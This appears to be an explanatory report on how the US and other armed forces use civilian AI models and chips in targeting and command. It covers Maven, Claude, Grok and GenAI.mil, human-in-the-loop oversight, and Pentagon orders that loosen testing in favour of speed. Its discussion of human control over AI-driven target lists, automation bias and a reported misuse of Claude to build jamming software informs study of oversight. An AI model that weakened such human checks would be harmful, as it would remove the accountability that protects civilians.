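# Civilian AI models and chips in war and military command, and when humans must intervene

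## What does AI-assisted military command mean, and where can a person step in?

AI-assisted military command is the use of machine-learning software to help commanders and their staffs decide what a force will do, by reading intelligence, finding possible targets, comparing plans and passing on orders. A person formally makes the decisions, but the software affects which options that person sees and how soon. Some of the best-known software comes from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which built their models for offices and consumers. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten of these projects, which included tools to identify targets, process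 surveillance and support tactical decisions.

### The targeting cycle and the kill chain

The US armed forces choose what to attack through a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. Its latest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Joint Chiefs revised the text in September 2024 and April 2026 but published neither edition. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the 2026 edition for an article that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

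The 2018 cycle has six phases. First, a commander sets objectives and priorities, and names anyone else who may approve targets. Intelligence staff then study the enemy's systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, open a file on each potential target and build target lists. In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects a ranked list, and planners assign forces to it. Units plan and carry out their missions in the fifth phase, and analysts judge the results in the sixth. The phases overlap, and some run at the same time.

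The second phase contains two checks, validation and target vetting. Every candidate target must pass validation, which means it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot). Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current, is optional. Commanders request it from the intelligence agencies when the risk of misreading a target is high, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that vetting every target would overload the agencies. If nobody questions what a building is, it can therefore reach the target list without an outside check. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

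The kill chain is a shorter sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target, and fixing means establishing what and exactly where it is. Tracking means keeping watch on it, and if the watchers lose it, they usually have to fix it again. In the target step, staff validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. Engaging covers the order and the attack, and assessing covers the first check of the damage and any case for a second strike.

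Most questions about a planned target are settled before it enters this sequence, so the steps mainly confirm earlier decisions. For an unscheduled target, called a target of opportunity, staff must settle the same questions during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs accepted that staff may know less about such a target before they strike it. Short kill chains predate the current generation of AI. The Joint Chiefs also noted that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

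### Three kinds of AI

Computer vision software takes in images or video and labels the objects in them. For example, it might draw a box around a shape, label it "truck" and score how closely it matches what the software was trained to label as a truck. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Staff use it to summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft plans. Steering software on board a weapon uses the view from the weapon's camera to control its fins or motors. In the last part of the flight, this is called terminal guidance.

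These systems fail in different ways. A vision model can label a farm lorry as a missile launcher. A language model can write a fluent summary that omits the one report casting doubt on the others, and a reader can't tell from the summary that it is missing. Steering software can lock onto the wrong vehicle in the final seconds, when it may be too late for anyone to correct it.

The March 2026 CBS News report *How the military is using AI in war* cites a source with direct knowledge of the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The source said Claude's main task was to sift large amounts of intelligence reporting, finding patterns, summarising findings and bringing up relevant items faster than an analyst could. Language models were not flying the aircraft or firing the missiles.

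How much control a person keeps depends on whether the software's output goes to a person or to the weapon's controls, not just on the kind of software. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, recognition software that marks tanks on an analyst's screen can also sit inside a drone and pick what the drone hits.

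### Why armed forces buy civilian technology

Dual-use models and chips are those that companies make for civilian markets and armed forces can also use. Buying them saves money because a developer sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, to millions of customers, so an army pays for access and adaptation rather than the full cost of training. This applies even more to chips, which are enormously expensive to design and manufacture, because the buyers of phones, cars and data centres cover most of the cost. Developers also release new models several times a year, while a military procurement programme can take many years to deliver anything. An armed force that built its own model would have to match developers' spending and keep doing so. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, signed in July 2025 and since cancelled, was worth $200 million,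 while a leading developer spends billions.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reported that an instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes this preference written guidance for software. The department must consider existing, open-source and commercial products before it develops new ones. The stated reasons are efficiency and faster delivery. Staff may enter non-public information only into approved generative AI tools that run on the department's own systems, so a civilian model used in war is usually a familiar product on a closed network. The supplier may still set conditions on its use.

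The suppliers of the weapons themselves have changed far less. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral now at a Washington think tank, told CBS News that traditional arms makers supplied 98% of the weapons in the war with Iran. He said newer companies contribute mostly to the analysis and planning before a launch.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system gathers or sorts information, or makes recommendations, while a person formally makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and supporting targeting. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, by the legal scholar Renato Wolf, defines these systems as software that may propose a plan, or a person as a target, but leaves the final decision to a human operator.

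The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The full definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator can override but need not direct. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon system.

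The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers only weapon systems, which leaves a gap. On a plain reading, a program that only proposes targets to a headquarters falls outside the directive, however heavily the headquarters relies on it.

Soldiers and lawyers often describe the same distinctions in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person has no part once the system is running. If the operator is cut off, or too tired or busy to respond, an attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

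One weapon can move between these arrangements with no change to its hardware. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on every attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In that case, the user has chosen to put the person in the loop. US policy does not require this choice. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement among the myths about the US directive on autonomous weapons, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

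### One strike, from satellite image to launch

Suppose a US headquarters is looking for rocket stores behind a front line. The strike described below is hypothetical, and real units divide the work in different ways.

In the morning a satellite passes over a town. A vision model scans several thousand frames, draws a box around a warehouse with two long vehicles in the yard, and labels the box "possible rocket transporter" with a score of 0.81. An imagery analyst sees this detection at the top of her queue. She can discard it, ask for another picture, or propose the building for the no-strike list if she recognises it as protected. She does not see the frames where the model marked nothing, so she is unlikely to notice what it missed.

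In the next step, the fix, software collects everything on file about the address, and a language model condenses forty reports into a paragraph. It describes a warehouse leased to a transport firm and probably used to store rockets since the spring. An intelligence officer reads the paragraph. If the tool links each statement to its source report, he can check the reports and might find that "since the spring" came from one informant. He can refuse to confirm the identification, which stops the process or sends it back to collecting evidence.

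Meanwhile, a drone circles the site, and tracking software follows the vehicles and counts the people going in. The drone's operator sees live video with the count on screen, and can report that the vehicles have left or that the people inside look like ordinary shoppers. Either report is a reason to halt and look again.

By early afternoon, the case fits on one page, drafted by a language model. Software has ranked three weapons by their predicted effect on the warehouse and estimated the harm to the houses next door. The commander and her legal adviser see the page, a map and a recommended course of action. They have more power to stop or change the strike than anyone else in the chain. They can refuse it, wait until the street is empty, choose a smaller weapon or ask for vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ruled out letting a casualty estimate alone settle the decision, so she has to weigh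 the case herself. But the page no longer includes the score of 0.81 or mentions the single informant, unless somebody chose to keep them in.

Once she approves, software sends the coordinates to an aircraft. The crew sees a point on a map and perhaps a live picture. They can hold fire if the picture does not match the order, and under the 2018 doctrine, identification continues throughout the engagement. After launch, the options depend on the weapon. A bomb on its way to fixed coordinates normally cannot be called back. An operator with a working data link may be able to turn a missile away. A drone with onboard steering may complete the attack even after the link has failed. Software later compares images from before and after the strike, and the analyst who reads them can prevent only a second strike.

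### When the person approves a list

The same commander might instead have an hour to review sixty warehouses, which is a minute for each. The software has screened 10,000 buildings, ranked these sixty, and determined much of what each page contains. She is in the loop for all sixty, since no strike goes ahead without her approval, but she will not consider the other 9,940 buildings. If she accepts nearly everything, her approval adds little to the software's selection. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

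Semi-autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to pick among them. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm arrives twenty minutes later to find the formation scattered. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a search for single tanks. The commander with her list is better placed than that operator because every building on it has an address and she can remove any of them before launch, provided she has the time and evidence to do so.

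Public statements rarely give enough detail to judge whether an officer would step in. Montgomery, an outside expert, estimated on CBS News that US forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them, with "a human" still in the loop. That is about one target every 86 seconds, around the clock. Without knowing how many officers shared the work, nobody can calculate how long a person looked at each target.

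The dependence can also begin before any list exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Human analysts were involved before the planned boarding, but their belief about the cargo came from the software.

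Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, thinks this is enough to justify separate international rules that would bar using a system's output as the primary basis for a decision to kill. The ICRC is more open to the tools and thinks they may reduce civilian harm if designed and used well, but it insists that the people who plan and carry out an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful. Both requirements are harder to meet when people spend only a minute on each building.

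The US doctrine of April 2026 describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reported. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the department used such systems for strikes, the sixty attacks would go ahead unless the commander stopped them within the hour.

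## Which civilian AI models does the US military use in command, and for what?

The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the data company Palantir built for the US military, lets users query civilian language models, first Anthropic's Claude and more recently xAI's Grok. Another platform, GenAI.mil, gives staff across the Defense Department models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, mostly for office work. Officials have published plenty of figures on how many people use these tools, but very little about what any one model did in a strike.

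### From drone footage to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) for a House subcommittee that analysts often spent sixteen-hour days looking for small signs of a threat. Maven's engineers used computer vision to scan the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

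Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir replaced it soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper is one of the fullest public accounts of the platform, but it relies partly on Palantir documents that are not public.

Detection had improved, but Stanley told the subcommittee that analysts still had to work across eight unconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides. The Maven team therefore sent engineers to work alongside military units and build software that fit how those units made decisions. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including its vision models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that officers use.

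In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered that the system become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He also moved its oversight to Stanley's office. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users in May 2026. CSIS had estimated about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Growth may have slowed, or Palantir and the department may count users differently.

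By September all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber, used Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Stanley's office was extending it to supplies, unit readiness and budgets, partly because the war with Iran had shown that planners needed a better view of how many munitions they would have over the following 90 days.

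### How a detection becomes a strike

Maven first brings data together. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to reporting by journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the inputs. Maven also draws on the intelligence agencies' databases of known sites, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). An outdated entry in one of these databases can therefore reach a target list, as seems to have happened with the school at Minab.

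Vision models then search the imagery, and a yellow box appears around each detected object on the user's map or video. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. Neither CSIS nor Defense One gives the minimum score a detection needs to appear. A lower minimum would show analysts more of the real objects but also more false alarms.

After locating an object, Maven compares it with other intelligence, such as database records about the site, to turn it into a proposed target. Commanders can ask for lists of proposed targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, Klare reported. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

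Next, the user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. In the department's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program.

So a person confirms the label, selects the target, chooses the weapon and orders the strike. Department policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. But the sequence CSIS describes has no step for target vetting or legal advice. Staff may do both outside the program, and Defense One describes a lawyer advising the commander during planning. A user could still move from a yellow box to an order without seeing on the same screen whether anyone had checked the intelligence behind it.

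CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour. It gave figures to support the claim about speed, but none on accuracy.

### What a language model adds

Maven could detect objects, combine data and assess damage before it had a language model. Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users ask questions in ordinary English instead of searching through menus and databases. Users can also upload documents for the model to analyse, and build assistants that have access to their unit's information.

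In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed some of this, saying that the system can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The department declined to give examples from the Iran war. Palantir's 2023 demonstration went further, showing an analyst ask about battlefield conditions, receive several proposed plans and move one of them forward in the same window. It illustrated planned features, so it is weak evidence of what officers do today.

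Language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from the vision models, according to Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS from Manson's book. This could reveal, for example, that the same trucks visit a site every week. An analyst can check a single detection by comparing its yellow box with the picture, but confirming a pattern drawn from thousands of detections by hand may take hours.

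The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that on one day of the war, Maven's users processed about 20 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. For 50,000 users, that averages 400,000 tokens each, or roughly 300,000 words. Nobody types that much in a day, so most of it was probably documents and data that software passed to the models automatically.

### What is documented about Claude in the Iran war

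Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models to put them on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there, and CSIS says Claude powered Maven's language features from then until spring 2026.

Officials have confirmed that the department relied heavily on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described this dependence as a shock, Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune*, and CSIS quotes him as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". But officials have said much less in public about Claude's role in the war. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used several AI tools to sift data in seconds, but he named none of them in the remarks that Klare quotes. In testimony in May, Stanley credited Maven with supporting the strikes and did not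 mention Claude or Anthropic.

The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the *Washington Post* that it was helping to identify and prioritise targets in real time, and two of them said that Claude and Maven together were used daily across most of the military, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The *Post* also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder. The *Wall Street Journal* listed intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations among Claude's uses at Central Command, according to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). The source who spoke to CBS News mainly described Claude reading and summarising intelligence.

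These accounts do not make clear whether Claude itself proposed targets. Defense One's analysis in March argued that Claude did not propose them directly. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the analysis described Claude as an interface that helps a person operate Maven's other parts, several of which are older than any language model. "The system suggested targets" could therefore mean that Claude chose them or that it passed on a list from another part of Maven.

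Later accounts sometimes drop this distinction. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The version that The News carried instead gives 1,000 as the number of targets US forces struck with Maven's help. The best-supported reading is that Claude helped staff search and summarise intelligence during the war, but its part in producing the target lists remains uncertain.

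The most explicit official statement about a language model in these strikes concerns Grok. According to Air Force Times, Stanley said in a June 2026 court filing that a government version of Grok had helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. He also said that Grok runs in Maven and supports targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. He did not explain what Grok did for any of the targets.

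The government had an interest in presenting Grok as vital in this statement, because it was defending a power plant that supplies xAI against a pollution lawsuit. There was also little time to deploy Grok before the war began on 28 February 2026, because xAI agreed terms with the department only that month, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Michael said that adding new models to classified systems takes a lot of work. Grok may have been ready in time for some tasks, but Stanley's statement does not establish that it replaced Claude during those four days.

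### GenAI.mil and the line between office and operations

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for its three million military and civilian personnel. In May 2026 it was still a secure but unclassified platform, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The platform offered Google's Gemini before adding tools from OpenAI and xAI.

Official figures for the platform's use are inconsistent. The Department of War's press release of 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reported more than 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Two weeks later, Stanley told Congress that the platform had more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents. The department may have counted every agent ever created in the first figure and only working agents in the second,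 but neither document explains the difference. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the number of users had reached 1.5 million by June.

Stanley also reported that the department had trained more than 30,000 people to use GenAI.mil. That is about one user in forty.

Most of the known tasks resemble ordinary office work. Stanley gave the example of searching federal law for what Congress requires of the department. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, told AP that the military often uses AI much as civilians do, for routine work that would take a person hours or days. Her examples included predicting when a helicopter needs maintenance and planning how to move large numbers of troops.

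An error in such work usually wastes time or money, and somebody can correct it. In operational use, the output feeds into a decision about where to send forces or what to attack, and there may be no chance to correct an error. The same platform can serve both kinds of use. Stanley told Congress that agents on GenAI.mil also give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A soldier could ask for this guidance while deciding whether to shoot or while studying for an exam.

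*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the related concern that as the same kind of tool spreads through office and operational systems, people may get used to it and give its answers less thought. Someone who has accepted a chatbot's summaries of travel rules for months has had little practice questioning its summary of a target file.

### The May 2026 agreements

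On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover classified networks at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The stated purposes are to combine data, improve awareness of a situation and support decisions in operations.

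The eight companies do not necessarily represent eight new models in use. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle largely supply computing infrastructure, and Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years. OpenAI told AP that its agreement was the one it had already announced around the start of March. Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work. In July, Warren pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released any model.

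Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies had not settled their contract details by the day of the announcement, and the department gave no date for their models to go live. After the dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, Michael presented the agreements as a way to avoid depending on one supplier.

Public information about what actually runs on these networks is patchy:

| Models | On unclassified GenAI.mil | On classified networks |
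|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not among the tools that Stanley listed in September 2026 | In Maven during the Iran war; President Trump ordered agencies to phase it out within six months, and its present status is unclear |
| Grok (xAI) | Yes | In Maven, according to Stanley's statement of June 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Agreement in May 2026; use unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's models | Yes | Agreement in 2026; use unconfirmed |
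| Nvidia's and Reflection's models | Not among the tools that Stanley listed | Agreements in May 2026; use unconfirmed |

According to Gizmodo, the government's filing in the power plant case described Grok as one of three proprietary models ready for important operations on both secret and top-secret networks. This suggests that at least two others were ready by June, but it does not establish that commanders were using them.

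### The orders to adopt AI faster

Two orders drive this expansion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo (Department of War, 2026). He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven leading projects. One is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had to give its first demonstration within six months.

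In the memo's best-known demand, Hegseth ordered Stanley's office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release. Speed of delivery must also be a main criterion in choosing what to buy. The 30-day order requires the department to be able to field a model that quickly, which is slightly weaker than requiring every new model to reach soldiers within 30 days. In practice, it still puts heavy pressure on anyone who wants to test a model for longer.

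Hegseth also created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, including the many checks that come from the department's own policies. His list of possible "blockers" includes contracting rules, testing and certification, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs to run on a military network). In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing now count as "operational risks".

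President Trump signed the second order on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers.
- **Adaptation:** they should start from commercial or open-source AI, and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
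- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable and controllable, agencies must test them, and no supplier may be able to switch them off or materially change them without government approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for lawful use and for civil liberties.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. He also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Kane and Chaudhry say NSPM-11 requires new models to be deployed within a month, but that deadline is in Hegseth's memo, not in the published text of NSPM-11.

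### Can testing keep up?

In his memo, Hegseth argues for speed by describing military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a late system is more dangerous than one that does not behave quite as intended. Because developers release new models so often, an army that spends two years testing one may field something much worse than what its own soldiers have on their phones. At a conference in September, Stanley similarly called the department's traditional way of working the riskiest option. He said that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes with the targets already marked, and that their procedures have to change to make use of that.

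Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this, and think the removal of old barriers was overdue, but argue that the department did not build enough capacity to evaluate the models it was admitting. It went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities, trained staff or lawyers. Language models need more testing than the older systems, which did one task and stayed the same after they were tested. A language model does many tasks, and its developer keeps replacing it with new versions that each need another test.

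They support the argument with HalluLens, a benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those results date from 2025 and do not cover the newest models or intelligence work. Nichols's article offers a more useful comparison from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Newer models are better overall, but an officer cannot assume that the latest one is better at a particular job.

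Hegseth's memo offers a partial answer, which is to give users the AI, collect their feedback within days and send out improvements. This works well for office software, where a bad answer is often obvious, but less well for targeting, because the people who approved a strike may not learn for weeks, if ever, that the target was wrong. The memo requires measures of speed, usage and "mission impact", but does not specifically require an error rate.

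NSPM-11 assigns some of the work of AI assurance but makes no single office responsible for all of it. It gave the secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a test range for AI in national security, but only if money is available. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right to object that Trump named no office to take charge of assurance and ordered no funding for it.

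Stanley has said his office tests its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense's account of his remarks includes no test results. In July, Warren asked the department how it checks targeting information produced by AI and how it compares models from different companies. Kane and Chaudhry report that the leading projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and they found no public statement about the projects' progress.

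The approval process is also slower than the department wants. Stanley said in September that it could still take 18 months to go from a first call for proposals to permission to run on the department's networks. His office is trying to shorten every stage and is testing AI tools to speed up approvals. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered were due for review by 3 October, almost nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day target.

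## How do other armed forces use civilian models?

Israel, China, Ukraine and NATO use civilian AI or computing in military work, and there is some evidence that Iran does too. Few of them are known to use it the way US forces use language models inside Maven. The cases range from software in daily use to systems that are only planned.

| Force | Civilian technology | Task | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
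| Israel | Microsoft's cloud storage and AI services | Storing and analysing intercepted phone calls | Officers approve strikes; accounts differ on how far they rely on software |
| China | DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models | Planning, intelligence and electronic warfare, mostly in tenders and prototypes | Military researchers call for human control; actual practice is unknown |
| Ukraine | Phones, tablets and cloud hosting | Sharing a live map and spotting vehicles in drone video | Commanders choose what to attack |
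| NATO | Palantir's Maven, including language models | Combining intelligence, planning and targeting | Headquarters staff use the output in their decisions |
| Iran | Claude, and Chinese satellite images labelled by AI | Tracking US ships and bases | Unknown |

### Israel: military software and American cloud services

Israel's two best-known targeting systems, the Gospel and Lavender, are military software, not commercial products. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* describes it as one of two main decision-support systems at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The Israeli military said in 2023 that the Gospel quickly extracts current intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim that each recommendation matches the analyst's own identification.

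Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. They described the system in April 2024 to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It compared surveillance data about each person, such as their contacts and changes of phone, with data about known militants. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. It produced names but not locations, so soldiers still had to find each person, and they often found them at home.

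The Israeli military disputes this description. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Some of the officers said they had spent only seconds on a name. In both accounts a person makes the formal decision, but they differ on whether the software scored people and how much checking came before a strike.

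According to Amnesty International, the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store, replay and analyse millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The unit intercepted the calls with its own equipment, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and used AI to analyse the audio, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Sources in the unit told the *Guardian* that the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes. If so, a commercial service supplied some of the evidence behind targets, but this does not establish that the Gospel or Lavender ran on Azure, or that an American model chose anyone to attack.

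On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling. Six weeks later, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit of the ministry. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International notes that it still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes.

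Microsoft's stated reason was that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It made no finding about targeting. Its reviewers examined the company's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers. So a cloud supplier can switch off a service within days and still depend on journalists to learn how a customer was using it.

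### China: many tenders, few confirmed systems

Procurement notices are the main public evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants from civilian models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of language models. That is few for a portal that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but the PLA does not publish everything it buys.

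Other reviews support the general finding. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the copy of its report in the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen, according to BusinessWorld's copy. Georgetown University researchers reviewed three years of PLA documents and found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

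Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers run mainly on processors and AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which covers military AI as a whole, eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI-related contracts were instead state-owned companies or defence research institutes. Newer companies may do better with DeepSeek contracts because adapting an existing model takes less money and fewer military connections than building a radar or a missile.

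PLA researchers value DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power than comparable models, so it can run on Chinese chips that are less advanced than the best American ones. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology want to use it in electronic warfare, where it would combine radar, satellite and drone data into a picture of enemy signals and suggest countermeasures to a commander. Papers from the university report some of the most favorable measurements of DeepSeek, and groups affiliated with the university have argued for adopting the model. Despite the wish to avoid foreign suppliers, Reuters found that the PLA and its affiliates were still looking for chips from Nvidia, the leading US designer, including types under US export controls.

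Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a prototype called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, a model that the US company Meta releases for download. They designed ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer military questions. Their paper describes an experiment, and there is no public evidence that any military unit uses ChatBIT.

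Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts that the company had banned, describes a more detailed case. A defence researcher in China used Claude to build a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The suite ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigned jamming flights to them over campaigns of several days. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including the academy behind ChatBIT. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the evidence comes from the company's own records. By Anthropic's account, the suite was a simulation that the researcher had revised 12 times, and nothing in the report indicates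 that a headquarters used it.

There is much less evidence of fielded systems. At a launch event, the arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle, the P60, which Communist Party officials promoted as an early example of DeepSeek in use, according to OODA Loop. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would use AI to scout in packs, DroneXL (2025) reported. Neither example shows that soldiers have the equipment. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its investigation had been built, according to TechCentral, and it cautioned that a patent does not prove that a technology works in practice. One of the clearest confirmed uses is in aircraft research. A senior engineer at the institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said that his team uses DeepSeek for this work.

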